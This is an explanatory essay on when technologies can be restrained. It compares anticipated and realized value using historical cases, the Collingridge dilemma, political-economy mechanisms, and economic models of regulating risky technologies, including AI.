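# Anticipated and Realized Value: When Can a Technology Still Be Restrained?

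## What does it mean to forgo a technology before it pays off?

Technological restraint is a decision by a state, company or profession to delay, limit or give up a technology it could pursue. Scholars disagree about how common such decisions are and what makes them last, and much of the disagreement concerns timing. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner before the first one had flown, when passenger demand was still only a forecast, and the project ended. In 1899 governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons, when bombing from the air was close to useless. That ban lapsed as aircraft improved and bombing became useful.

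The two cases suggest that a technology is easier to give up before it pays off than after, but they can't establish this because they differ in many other ways. For example, one was a government subsidy and the other was a promise among military rivals.

To *forgo* a technology is to leave it undeveloped or unused even though someone expects to gain from it. *Anticipated value* is the benefit people expect from a technology but have not yet received. *Realized value* is the benefit a technology already delivers to identifiable users, owners or armed forces. Many technologies have both. For example, a product with a million customers may also have investors who expect it to reach a billion.

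A *binding limit* stops someone from doing what they could and would otherwise do now. A law can be in force without binding in this sense. Suppose a country bans cargo drones that carry more than 100 kilograms, and the law takes effect in 2030, when the best drone on sale can carry 20. For six years, everyone obeys the law without giving anything up. The limit starts to bind in 2036, when a manufacturer builds a drone that can carry 150 kilograms and hospitals want to order it. If the legislature repeals the ban in 2037, it will have been in force for seven years but binding for only one.

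If an investor planned to fund a heavy drone in 2032 but dropped the plan because of the law, the limit was already binding on that investor four years before any hospital noticed. A limit on use can therefore constrain development quite early, but showing that it did requires evidence that somebody changed their plans.

### The timing claim

Let V be the total value people attach to a technology, after allowing for delay and for the chance that it fails. Part of it, R, is realized and the rest, A, is anticipated, so V = R + A. The timing claim is that, for a given harm and V, people are more likely to adopt restraint when R is zero or close to it, and restraint adopted then lasts longer. The rival view is that only V matters, so people will defend a dollar they expect as hard as a dollar they already receive.

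This version of the claim can be proved wrong. It would be doubtful if backers of promising but unsold technologies usually defeated attempts at restraint, or if governments gave up technologies that already delivered value about as readily as unproven ones. Testing its second half requires measuring time from when a limit starts to restrict what people do. Otherwise, the six years when the drone law was idle would count as successful restraint. Holding V equal is difficult because early estimates of V are guesses, often made by promoters, and the historical record doesn't contain matched pairs.

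Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts (a group that studies how AI may develop), makes a version of the claim in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023): "Regulation to prevent innovation is much easier than regulation to prevent proliferation." He argues that once a technology exists, other countries can copy the designs and skills, and its benefits are clear. Only the clear benefits bear on the claim that a technology is easier to restrain before it pays off. Easy copying would make a technology harder to stop even if it had never made money.

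The same two kinds of reason appear in *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), which asks how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Most of the routes he lists are technical, such as chips spreading too widely to track, but a few are political. He expects the most visible downsides of restraint to grow as the economy, armies and daily life come to depend on AI, which is the timing claim applied to one technology. But he also observes that investors are already building on the assumption of further progress, and that companies may win public support by promising benefits that have yet to arrive. On his account, anticipated value also generates opposition to restraint. The timing claim depends on how much opposition it generates compared with realized value.

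### Two claims that are easy to confuse with it

Technologies of low value are surely easier to forgo than technologies of high value. Many technologies that governments dropped early were also poor bets, and a programme that would have lost money anyway gives us little evidence about whether it was cancelled at a good moment. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists features that seem to have helped past restraint, including a long development path with an uncertain payoff and "no intermediate profitable use cases". An uncertain payoff lowers V, while the absence of profitable uses along the way keeps R at zero, whatever V is. The two often occur together in the historical cases, so their effects are hard to separate.

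The timing claim also does not imply that early rules are wiser, since an early rule can be easy to pass and still be bad. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, a review of Maas's book on AI governance, gives examples of mistakes both in restricting a technology and in leaving it alone. He thinks the United States fell behind in stem-cell research after a moratorium in 2001, and that governments left social media alone for two decades and are still struggling with the results. He also cites the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984, which, read literally, made sharing a password with one's spouse punishable by jail.

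An early rule can also be effective without being easy to pass. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) uses the analogy of a pandemic, in which lockdowns and border closures work far better before the disease has spread, even though officials then know less about it. The analogy covers only how well these measures work. The public is quite possibly less willing to accept a lockdown while few people are ill.

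### The Collingridge dilemma

The timing claim resembles a better-known argument by the British scholar David Collingridge. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that avoiding a technology's unwanted effects requires knowing about the harm, whether present or future, and having a way to change the technology to prevent it. He thought these two conditions seldom hold together. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) quotes his remark that early on, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". By the time the need is plain, change has become slow and expensive.

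Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 engineers and governments could easily have altered how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the smog or the lead in petrol. By the time everyone could see the harm, it was very hard to change how cars were built and used.

Collingridge used "control" to mean more than fixing faults. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe it as how effectively, cheaply and quickly the wider society, including people whom firms and ministries normally leave out, can redirect a technology. Collingridge used the term "control cost" for the cost of remedying a mistaken decision. A society can control a technology in this sense without giving it up. Removing lead from petrol, for example, did not require drivers to give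 up their cars. The timing claim could therefore hold where the dilemma does not, because a society might find a technology easy to alter and still be unable to give it up.

Collingridge argued that technologies become harder to control mainly because they become entrenched. Other technologies adapt to the one in question, until changing it means changing many of them as well. Scale makes this worse. Large units with long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialized infrastructure may be cheap to run, but they are slow and costly to correct if the decision to build them was wrong. He applied this argument to nuclear power, high-rise housing, irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. He also blamed the dogmatism of experts, who tend to be optimistic about the work large organizations commission from them, and competition, which can leave every rival perfecting the same design while nobody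 explores another.

Collingridge also described a less familiar mechanism, the "hedging circle". Energy planners assume generous growth in demand, just in case, and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the extra supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. The expected benefit is enough to justify each new station before anyone has used its electricity. Competition can also lock in a design while its benefits are still only forecast. So not every mechanism on Collingridge's list requires a technology to have succeeded first, which is some evidence for the rival view that anticipated value alone can block restraint.

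Influenced by the philosopher Karl Popper, Collingridge held that people decide about new technologies in ignorance, without even reliable odds, and so cannot choose the option with the best expected result. His remedy was to choose an option that is easy to correct. On his definition, which Croy quotes, a decision is highly corrigible when people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and when its costs are small and can be removed quickly and cheaply. He regarded this as equivalent to choosing systems that are easy to control and to keeping future options open. In practice, it favours many small power plants over a few enormous ones, and options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a correction would cost. Collingridge admitted that this flexibility is usually expensive.

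### Objections to the dilemma

One criticism is that the dilemma exaggerates how little people know early on. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. For example, a new engine still burns fuel and emits gases whose chemistry is well understood. Regulators still tend to act late, cleaning up only after millions of dirty cars are on the road, but the article concludes that in rich democracies they have mostly caught up.

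The article makes a similar case about nuclear power, which Collingridge saw as the clearest instance of his dilemma. The risks were hard to calculate, but a small number of competent operators could build precaution into equipment and training. The article puts projected public deaths from radiation at zero for Three Mile Island and close to zero for Fukushima. Chernobyl is the exception, with roughly 35 deaths soon after the accident and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths. The article concedes that the dilemma still applies when the mechanism of harm is new, the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, or the technology is a diffuse and loosely defined capability.

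This is good evidence against a fatalistic reading of Collingridge. It is weaker evidence against the timing claim, because in nearly all these successes people kept the technology and made it safer.

Croy objects to Collingridge's remedy, corrigibility. Corrigibility costs money, so a developer has to decide how much of it to buy, and that depends on how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge had ruled out that knowledge. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars. Croy argues that if ignorance were total, there would be no reason to prefer one path over another. He thinks it is usually partial. The effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of the first cars. He gives more modest advice, that some of the options under development should always be corrigible. This seems right, and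 it preserves much of what Collingridge wanted.

Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, complain that Collingridge never made clear what he meant by "early" and "late". They add that his criteria, taken seriously, might stop anyone from developing new technologies. The timing claim is somewhat less vague because it ties "early" to an event, the first delivery of value to identifiable people, though that event can also be hard to pinpoint.

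Knowledge also may not accumulate during a delay. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that insisting on evidence before acting can make the evidence harder to gather. If so, waiting may use up the period when a technology is easy to restrain without producing the knowledge that was supposed to justify the wait. Collingridge thought his dilemma could be overcome, and proposed corrigibility as the way to do it.

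### Two collections of cases

Arguments about restraint rely heavily on two collections of historical examples. One was compiled by Maas, now at the Institute for Law & AI. *Paths Untaken* (2022) defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. His survey is much broader than this definition and includes many kinds of delay and abandonment, whether one actor chose to hold back, several coordinated, or outsiders imposed the limit. Maas has put the longlist at about 160 candidate cases. He rates the strength of restraint in each case and admits that the ratings are subjective.

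Some of the entries are clearly restraint in the sense used here. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, and states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had considered or begun. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for some five thousand years, but apparently because nobody had thought of it, which is not restraint. Maas attributes the decline of the electric car in early twentieth-century America to a taste for touring and to the petrol car's more masculine image. Weak batteries are at least as plausible a cause, and if they were the cause, the decline was an ordinary commercial failure.

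Maas also recognizes the opposite error, that historians may undercount restraint because failed arms control is easier to remember than a weapon that was never built. They may also wrongly assume that a state that held back must have judged the technology unworkable.

The other collection is narrower. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about downsides that would not directly affect that actor. A company that drops a product over ethical objections or risks to strangers qualifies, but one that drops it for fear of bankruptcy does not. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three investigated cases: geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers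 on purpose. It also has a longer list of plausible cases that have yet to be investigated, including airships, fracking and human genetic engineering. Episodes such as AI winters (slumps in AI research) are on a separate list of failures to pursue value.

That definition depends heavily on the phrase "capture substantial value". Rick Korzekwa, who summarized the three case studies in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (2023), considers it the weakest point, because society might have gained a great deal from each technology, but it is unclear how much of the gain any one actor could have kept. This matters because an actor who could not have collected the value was never very tempted.

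Neither collection sorts its cases by whether the technology was already delivering value when it was restrained. AI Impacts selects cases by motive, so it lists geoengineering, which has never delivered anything, alongside nuclear power, which was generating electricity in many countries when opposition grew. To test the timing claim with either list, one must establish when each technology first delivered value and when the limit on it first took effect. Because both lists gather cases in which somebody held back, neither can be used to estimate how often attempts at restraint fail. That estimate would need to count failures such as the balloon ban as well as cases like the airliner.

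## Why might restraint get harder once people are benefiting?

The timing claim is more believable if receiving a benefit makes people defend it harder than they would if they only expected it. Economists and political scientists have proposed several reasons why this might happen, mostly while studying trade policy, lobbying, people's attachment to coffee mugs and the persistence of keyboard layouts. Some of these reasons also apply when people are merely confident that they will benefit, and other forces make restraint easier as time passes.

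### Winners find out who they are

In Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened their economies to trade against the wishes of business, which later became the new policy's strongest defender. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, attribute the change to uncertainty, since few firms could tell before the reform whether they would gain from it. The same reasoning applies to a new technology.

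Suppose 100 voters must decide whether to allow one. Forty of them are sure to gain 1 each. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 1 and 40 will lose 1, but none of them knows which group they will be in. Each of the 60 therefore expects

(1/3 × 1) + (2/3 × −1) = −1/3.

All 60 vote no, and the technology loses by 60 to 40. If it had gone ahead, 60 people would have found that they gained from it, and a vote to keep it would have passed by 60 to 40.

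Total gains are 60 and total losses are 40 at both votes, so restraint has become harder even though neither the harm nor V has changed, as the timing claim predicts. Fernandez and Rodrik get this result with voters who compare expected gains and losses, so it doesn't require voters to be timid, irrational, or attached to money they have already spent.

A rejection also tends to last. Voters who turn the technology down don't learn who would have gained from it, so they have no reason to vote differently next year. This fits the claim that early restraint is more durable, but only if voters don't learn from elsewhere, for example by seeing who gained in a neighbouring country that allows the technology.

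The vote depends on what people know. If the 20 learned who they were from a reliable forecast, the technology would win by 60 to 40 before it had benefited anyone. In practice, people usually find out by using the technology.

The model can also produce the opposite result. In another of Fernandez and Rodrik's examples, scaled here to 100 voters, 10 are sure to gain 0.3. Of the other 90, 20 will gain 0.3 and 70 will lose 0.067. Each of the 90 expects to gain about 0.015, so all 100 vote yes. The 70 who then discover that they have lost form a large majority for restraint and can vote for repeal, even though everyone knew the correct odds beforehand. Fernandez and Rodrik still think the model is biased towards the status quo, because voters can correct a mistaken yes but don't find out when a no was mistaken. Voters who foresee a repeal may also vote no at the start, because they would pay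 the cost of adjusting for only a short benefit.

A later comment on the model, also called *Resistance to Reform* (2004), adds that people move into whatever activities a reform rewards and then vote to keep it. They may do so even if they would have rejected the reform had they fully known its effects. Suppose 25 of the 70 losers retrain for jobs that the technology has created and come to prefer keeping it. Repeal now fails by 55 to 45, because use of the technology has created supporters that a forecast alone could not have created.

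The model fails as an argument for early restraint when decisions reflect how much people care as well as how many people are on each side. Fernandez and Rodrik acknowledge that if lobbying were costless, every reform that raised total income would pass. In the first example, the 40 sure winners would together pay up to 40 to get the technology, while the 60 doubters would together pay at most 20 to stop it.

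The model also assumes that nothing changes without a vote, but companies rarely need one to launch a product. If nobody puts a ban on the ballot, the technology goes ahead, the people who gain from it find out that they do, and the bias towards the status quo starts to work in its favor.

### Beneficiaries organize

Lobbying always has costs, and some people bear more of them than others. In *collective action*, Olson (2008) explains why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. Everyone in the group benefits from the result whether or not they helped pay for it, so each member weighs the full cost of their own contribution against only a share of the benefit.

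Suppose defeating a ban is worth $100 million to an industry of ten equal firms. Each firm would gain $10 million, so any one would pay for an $8 million campaign by itself. If the same $100 million is spread over a million users, each would gain $100, and none would fund the campaign. Olson observes that no major country has an organization that works mainly for consumers and includes most of them.

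Large groups can organize if they have what Olson calls selective incentives, which reward people who contribute or punish those who don't. For example, some unions make membership a condition of employment, and American farm organizations deduct their dues from the rebates farmers receive from cooperatives. These arrangements take time to set up and usually need skilful leaders. They are much easier to create among people who already share a workplace or profession. Olson notes that people who would profit from entering a closed trade almost never have selective incentives.

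The future users and workers of an untried technology are not yet organized, whereas the industry it threatens may have had a trade association for decades. Marginal Revolution's *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* (2021) summarizes Olson's later argument that organized interests slow the adoption of new technologies. So the opponents may well be better organized at first, but their advantage shrinks as the technology gains workers and suppliers of its own.

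When a few large firms expect most of the gain from a technology, they can organize against restraint before the gain arrives, so acting early may not avoid their opposition. Olson shows that the member of a group with the most at stake may pay for the common benefit alone while the others contribute nothing. A firm can decide to do this based on forecast profits as easily as current ones. Current revenue helps to fund the campaign, but investors can fund it too. Dispersed beneficiaries usually can't organize in advance, and may not manage it even after years of using the technology, though the prospect of losing their votes can still deter politicians from a ban.

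### Losing something feels worse than missing out on it

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued that people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, a tendency they called loss aversion. In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler looked for something similar in markets. They gave coffee mugs to a random half of the people in a room and then let everyone trade.

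The experimenters handed out the mugs at random, so about half should have ended up with people who liked them more than their first owners did, but far fewer were traded. In one experiment the median owner wanted $5.75 for a mug, while the median buyer would pay only $2.25. When the experimenters replaced the mugs with tokens that had a set cash value, people traded about as much as theory predicted, so the trouble or cost of trading is unlikely to explain the result for mugs.

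The effect on restraint could be large. Suppose that the first 100 voters all know in advance who will win, and that they feel a loss twice as strongly as an equal gain. Before adoption, 60 people expect to gain 1 each and 40 expect to lose 1 each, so the felt losses total 80 and the gains 60. After adoption, once everyone is used to the new situation, withdrawing the technology would take 1 from each of the 60 and give 1 back to each of the 40. The felt losses from withdrawal would total 120 and the gains 40. The stronger feeling is now in favour of the technology instead of against it, although nobody has learned anything new about who wins.

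Trading mugs is very different from passing legislation, and Franciosi and colleagues (1996) point out that the experiment did not control for income effects. The owners had just received something for free, so they were slightly richer than the buyers, which could explain part of the gap. Other researchers have asked whether owning a thing makes people like it more, without any special dislike of losses. This may not matter much for restraint, because users would be reluctant to give up what they have in either case.

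The result for tokens matters more because it suggests that the effect is weak for things people hold only for their cash value. If so, a patient who relies on a device should try harder to keep it than to obtain an equal expected gain, while the firm that sells the device may show no such difference.

Loss aversion requires people to regard a benefit as already theirs. People usually come to feel this way by using a technology, but a promise can be enough. Someone who has sold a house to take a job at a plant opening next year will feel its cancellation as a loss, even though the plant has produced nothing. Someone who owns AI shares may likewise think of last month's price as theirs and feel any fall from it as a loss. A vague hope that the technology will someday be useful probably won't have this effect.

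### Users and suppliers adapt

Collingridge's account of entrenchment resembles one in economics. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models technologies that improve as more people adopt them. One technology gains an early lead by accident, which makes it more attractive to the next adopter, and its lead grows. Eventually the economy is locked in to a technology that may not be the best one, and ordinary taxes or subsidies won't easily dislodge it.

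Adoption can also make a technology more valuable to each user without improving it. The encyclopedia entry *path dependence* gives the example of railway gauge, the distance between the rails. A railway gains more from a gauge when more of its connecting lines use it. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example, arguing that the spread of touch typing locked in the standard keyboard layout even though better ones existed.

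According to *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence*, escape requires the present value of the gain from switching to exceed the cost of switching. Present value is what future sums are worth today after discounting for time and risk. Suppose a city would gain $5 million a year forever by replacing a polluting system, and it discounts the future at 5 percent a year. The gain is worth $5 million ÷ 0.05 = $100 million today. If switching costs $60 million while few people have adapted to the system but $150 million ten years later, the city will switch early but not late, even though the annual gain is the same.

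David's history of the keyboard has many critics. Lewin's *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001) reviews the challenge by Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, who disputed both the accuracy of the story and the wider theory. Galbraith and Kay, in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity* (2025), think David's article left many readers with two misconceptions. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes laboratory markets in which Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no participants who stayed with an inferior product.

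This is decent evidence against the idea that markets often get stuck with bad products. It is less relevant to restraint, where the usual worry is harm to other people. A technology can be the best one available to its users and still harm strangers, and those users may have no reason to give it up. Giving it up will also be harder after they have trained, built and bought around it. It is hardest when no substitute exists, a case that did not arise in the keyboard debate.

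Users mostly can't adapt to a technology until it is delivered, but suppliers often move earlier. Arthur found that rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can make lock-in worse, and the energy planners Collingridge described built power stations for demand that did not yet exist. The owner of a half-finished factory with specialized equipment has a reason to fight a ban, and so does a town that has built roads and houses for the workers. Lock-in can therefore begin before any value is realized, if people are confident enough to spend money in anticipation of it. It should be weak for a technology that exists only as a design.

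### Parties agree before they know whom a rule will hurt

Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued that people agree more easily on a rule when they can't predict how it will affect them. In one of their examples, a dairy farmer opposes a cut in milk price supports but might accept a general rule against all political interference in prices. The farmer knows what the cut would cost, but the general rule would change so many other prices that its effect is hard to work out. Someone facing that uncertainty has reason to choose rules that would be tolerable however things turned out.

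They called this a veil of uncertainty. Young's *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991) distinguishes it from the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people don't know their own place in society. Behind a veil of uncertainty, people know who they are but can't tell how an arrangement will affect their interests over time.

Before anyone has built a weapon, no government can be sure who would build the best version, so none knows how much it would give up by agreeing to a ban. After one government has tested a working weapon, it knows what it would give up, and its rivals know what they would gain from the ban.

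Uncertainty about who will win and lose prevents change in Fernandez and Rodrik's model, but helps people agree in Brennan and Buchanan's. Both arguments imply that uncertainty favors a ban on an untried technology, because agreeing to the ban keeps things as they are. They could conflict over a rule requiring people to stop something they already do.

Brennan and Buchanan's argument works best for rules that are general and lasting. If a rule targets one product that three known companies plan to sell next year, there is little doubt about whom it will hurt. A confident forecast can have the same effect. A government that expects to lead in a technology already has reason to refuse a ban, even if its forecast is wrong. So the argument can apply before a technology has produced any value, provided the parties believe they know their future positions.

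Uncertainty may also produce weaker agreements. In *Sugaring off*, a review of his research on environmental agreements, Young (2012) argues that the greater the uncertainty, the more likely parties are to attach conditions, make it easy to leave or set an expiry date. If he is right, early limits should be easier to adopt but also easier to abandon, whereas the timing claim predicts that they will last longer.

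Still, agreements often outlast the circumstances that produced them. Marc Levy and colleagues, in *The Study of International Regimes*, describe research on the treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Influential US agencies wanted a missile-defence programme that would have violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union was building an illegal early-warning radar at Krasnoyarsk. In both countries, the treaty let opponents of these policies argue that a breach could damage the country's reputation and destroy an agreement they valued.

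This is good evidence that a limit can survive after it becomes inconvenient. It is weaker evidence about realized value, because the treaty restrained an American missile shield whose benefits were still only hoped for. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### Why restraint might get easier instead

Fernandez and Rodrik mention the economist Anne Krueger's idea of "identity bias", that the public sympathizes more with known losers than with unknown ones. A technology has no victims before people use it, so its opponents have no injured person to present to a committee, although campaigners have sometimes made future injuries vivid. Once people use the technology, some are eventually injured, and opponents can then point to them.

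Once a technology is in use, public sympathy can favour either side, because a ban would hurt some people, such as patients who rely on a device, while the technology itself may hurt others. Much depends on whether the harm becomes apparent as quickly as the benefit. The harm from leaded petrol became clear much later. A technology is probably hardest to restrain during such a gap, when it has satisfied users and no visible victims. Restraint may become easier once the harm is visible, even while realized value (R) is still high.

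Exaggerated hopes can also make early restraint difficult. Suppose promoters persuade the public that a technology is worth 100, and it turns out to be worth 30. As it enters use, R rises from 0 to 30, but V falls from 100 to 30. People may then defend it less fiercely than they did before it was in use. The timing claim compares technologies with the same V, so this example doesn't contradict it. But a government has to deal with the value people believe in when it acts, so the advice to act early could be wrong even if the timing claim is right. Disappointment helps restraint only if it comes before too many people have adapted to the technology, and only if promoters can't move the same hopes to the next version.

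Rivals who fear being second have a reason to develop a technology even before anyone has benefited from it. Suppose two states are deciding whether to develop a weapon. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If only one develops it, that state gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both develop it, each gets 1. Each state does better by developing the weapon whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 if the other develops it. Both therefore go ahead and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Levy and colleagues note that the incentive to cheat in such situations makes monitoring and enforcement central to any agreement.

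Every number in that example could be a forecast. If a test shows that the weapon barely works, the payoff from developing it alone might fall from 4 to 2. Each state would then prefer to hold back if it trusted the other to do the same. A successful test might raise the payoff from 4 to 6 and make an agreement harder to keep, but both states already had a reason to develop the weapon before the test.

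## When is it better to wait, and when to use a technology and learn?

People who wait to use a technology go without its benefits in the meantime. Waiting can still be worthwhile if it saves them from a mistake they couldn't undo. Economists first showed this for land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered wild land that people could develop now or later. Once people develop a valley, they can't turn it back into wilderness, and they don't yet know how much future generations would value that wilderness.

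The usual test averages the possible outcomes and approves the project if the average gain is positive. Arrow and Fisher showed that this test approves too much development when people will learn more later. If people leave the valley alone, they can still build after finding that few care about it, but they can't undo the building if they find that many do. Leaving the valley alone therefore has some extra value, even to a decision-maker who doesn't mind risk. Henry called this the irreversibility effect that same year.

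Economists now call this extra value of waiting *quasi-option value*. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible decision. Waiting has this value only if the outcome is uncertain, people can't undo the choice without loss, and they can learn something during the delay. Restraint can also cause irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients while regulators hold back a drug that works.

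### A two-period example

Suppose using a technology yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods. With probability 0.2 the technology is harmful, in which case using it in period two also causes harm of 10. After period one, everyone learns whether it is harmful. If it is harmful and already in use, the government stops it with probability q.

Using it from the start yields 1 in period one. In period two it yields another 1 if it is safe, which has probability 0.8. If it is harmful and the government fails to stop it, the result is 1 − 10 = −9. The expected total is

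1 + 0.8 + 0.2(1 − q)(−9) = 1.8q.

If the truth about the technology's safety emerges whether or not anyone uses it, a government can wait until period two and then allow the technology only if it is safe. In this case, waiting is worth 0.8, and early use is better only if q exceeds 0.44.

If the truth can be learned only through use, a government that waits knows no more in period two than it did at the start. Allowing the technology then would be worth 1 − (0.2 × 10) = −1, so the government would never allow it, and waiting is worth 0. Early use is better for any q above zero.

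That last result depends on the size of the harm. If the harm is 20 instead of 10, early use is worth 3.8q − 2, so it is better than never using the technology only if q exceeds 0.53, even though using it is the only way to learn the truth.

The example also shows the difference between two meanings of "option value". *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) describes quasi-option value as the value of learning for someone who has held back. Here it is 0.8, because waiting is worth 0.8 with learning and nothing without it. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's related measure, from investment theory, is the net value of holding back. If q is 0.25, early use is worth 0.45, so the net value of waiting is only 0.35. A government needs this net value to decide whether to wait.

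### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses (a disaster), in which case some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. People learn about the risk over time, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched, and each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

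A planner should move a sector to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it. That loss is the chance that disaster strikes soon, times the chance that the sector can't switch back, times the present value of what it would then lose. The least dangerous sectors should go first, and the others should follow as confidence grows. Adoption is therefore gradual, usually starting slowly and then speeding up.

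When the potential damage is large, faster technological growth should eventually mean slower adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does proportionally more damage when it goes wrong, so faster growth makes it worse to be stuck with a harmful technology. A short delay also loses only a small share of the benefit when most of that benefit lies far in the future. The result reverses for sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output.

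In their numerical example, the initial probability of disaster is 20 percent, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the sectors using the technology can't switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology's productivity grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

These numbers depend on the model's assumptions. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning is slow, so 20 years without a disaster lower the probability of one only from 20 percent to about 8 percent. They also assume that the new technology starts out exactly as productive as the old one, so the first years of delay lose almost no output. A technology that was already much more productive than the one it replaced would justify faster adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman also stress how uncertain the inputs are.

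They also find that firms adopt a technology too quickly when they bear only part of the damage it causes. A separate tax for each sector could correct this but would require detailed knowledge of the harms. A cruder policy is to keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it has a safer record.

### Learning by use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, asks the same question but models learning differently. In his two-period model, the probability that people discover a technology is harmful equals the share of the economy that has adopted it, so they learn nothing if nobody uses it.

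When adoption is reversible, learning from use can justify trying a technology that people expect to do more harm than good at first. Suppose full use yields a benefit of 1 per period, and there is a 0.3 chance that the technology is harmful, in which case it also does harm of 5 per period. The first period has an expected value of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. But full use reveals whether the technology is harmful, so the government can then drop it if it is and keep it otherwise. This gives the second period an expected value of 0.7. Ignoring discounting, the total is 0.2, which is better than never trying the technology.

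When adoption is irreversible, the best choice may be to adopt partially. With the same benefit and harm but a 0.2 chance that the technology is harmful, a single period of use breaks even on average. If the government adopts a share x in period one, it receives a warning with probability 0.2x and can then spare the remaining share, 1 − x, from a net loss of 4. The plan is therefore worth 0.8x(1 − x) on average, which is highest when x is one half. It is worth nothing at either extreme, because the government learns nothing without adoption and has nobody left to protect after full adoption.

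In the alternative, which Gans calls "lab learning", people can discover harm without deploying the technology. He thinks it works well for things like drugs and building materials, but less well when harm depends on how people respond. For example, a new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but change behaviour once everyone uses it.

A small trial falls between waiting and full release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) describes a developer who can release a product to a limited group before deciding whether to release it to everyone. A larger group is more likely to reveal the product's harms. The developer is more optimistic than the regulator and bears little or none of the harm to others.

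Making the developer pay for any damage is not enough if the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. Suppose a release would earn $50 million, and the regulator sees a 10 percent chance of $1 billion in damage while the developer sees a 1 percent chance. The regulator would refuse because it expects $100 million in damage, but the developer would go ahead because it expects to pay only $10 million. Charging in advance for the damage the regulator expects would stop this release, but an optimistic developer would still expect too much from trials and make them too large. A tax that corrected for this would have to depend on what the developer believes, so the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be pessimistic.

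Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the regulator should instead decide whether a product needs a trial, and then use the results to approve or withdraw it. In the first example above, a trial on 5 percent of users that revealed the truth would be worth 0.76, even if the government could never take the technology away from those users. That is nearly as much as the 0.8 from waiting when the truth emerges by itself. The trial's advantage shrinks if the harm appears only at full scale, and the recommended policy also assumes that the government can still reject the product after seeing the results.

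In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) consider a regulator who doesn't know what the developer could learn. The developer learns in private as research proceeds, always wants to take the research at least as far as the regulator does, and can't unlearn what it has discovered. The paper finds that the policy with the best worst-case result combines a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on research up to a certain level, and a ban on going beyond it.

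Below the limit, the regulator can leave the developer alone because bad news that stops an eager developer would have stopped the regulator too. The limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. For example, a developer might continue as long as it thinks the technology is at least 60 percent likely to be safe, while the regulator would want 90 percent. Each month without an accident raises the developer's estimate slightly, from 60 to 61 and then to 62, so it never stops. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research doesn't protect against this, and the worst outcome under it can be arbitrarily bad. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit, but only in response to what it has learned itself.

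### Combining the two

In these models, people learn about a technology either from the passage of time or from using it. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for both. In each period, a developer chooses how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The developer may learn from each increase in scale and from each period that passes, and the regulator knows no more than the developer does. The developer also cares less than the regulator about harm to others, or gains more from success.

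The policy with the best worst-case result is a cap on how far the technology can go in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. A developer that stays below the cap gives up immediate profit, so it has probably received bad news or expects to learn something by waiting. Either reason would also matter to the regulator, so the regulator should never penalize a developer for going slowly.

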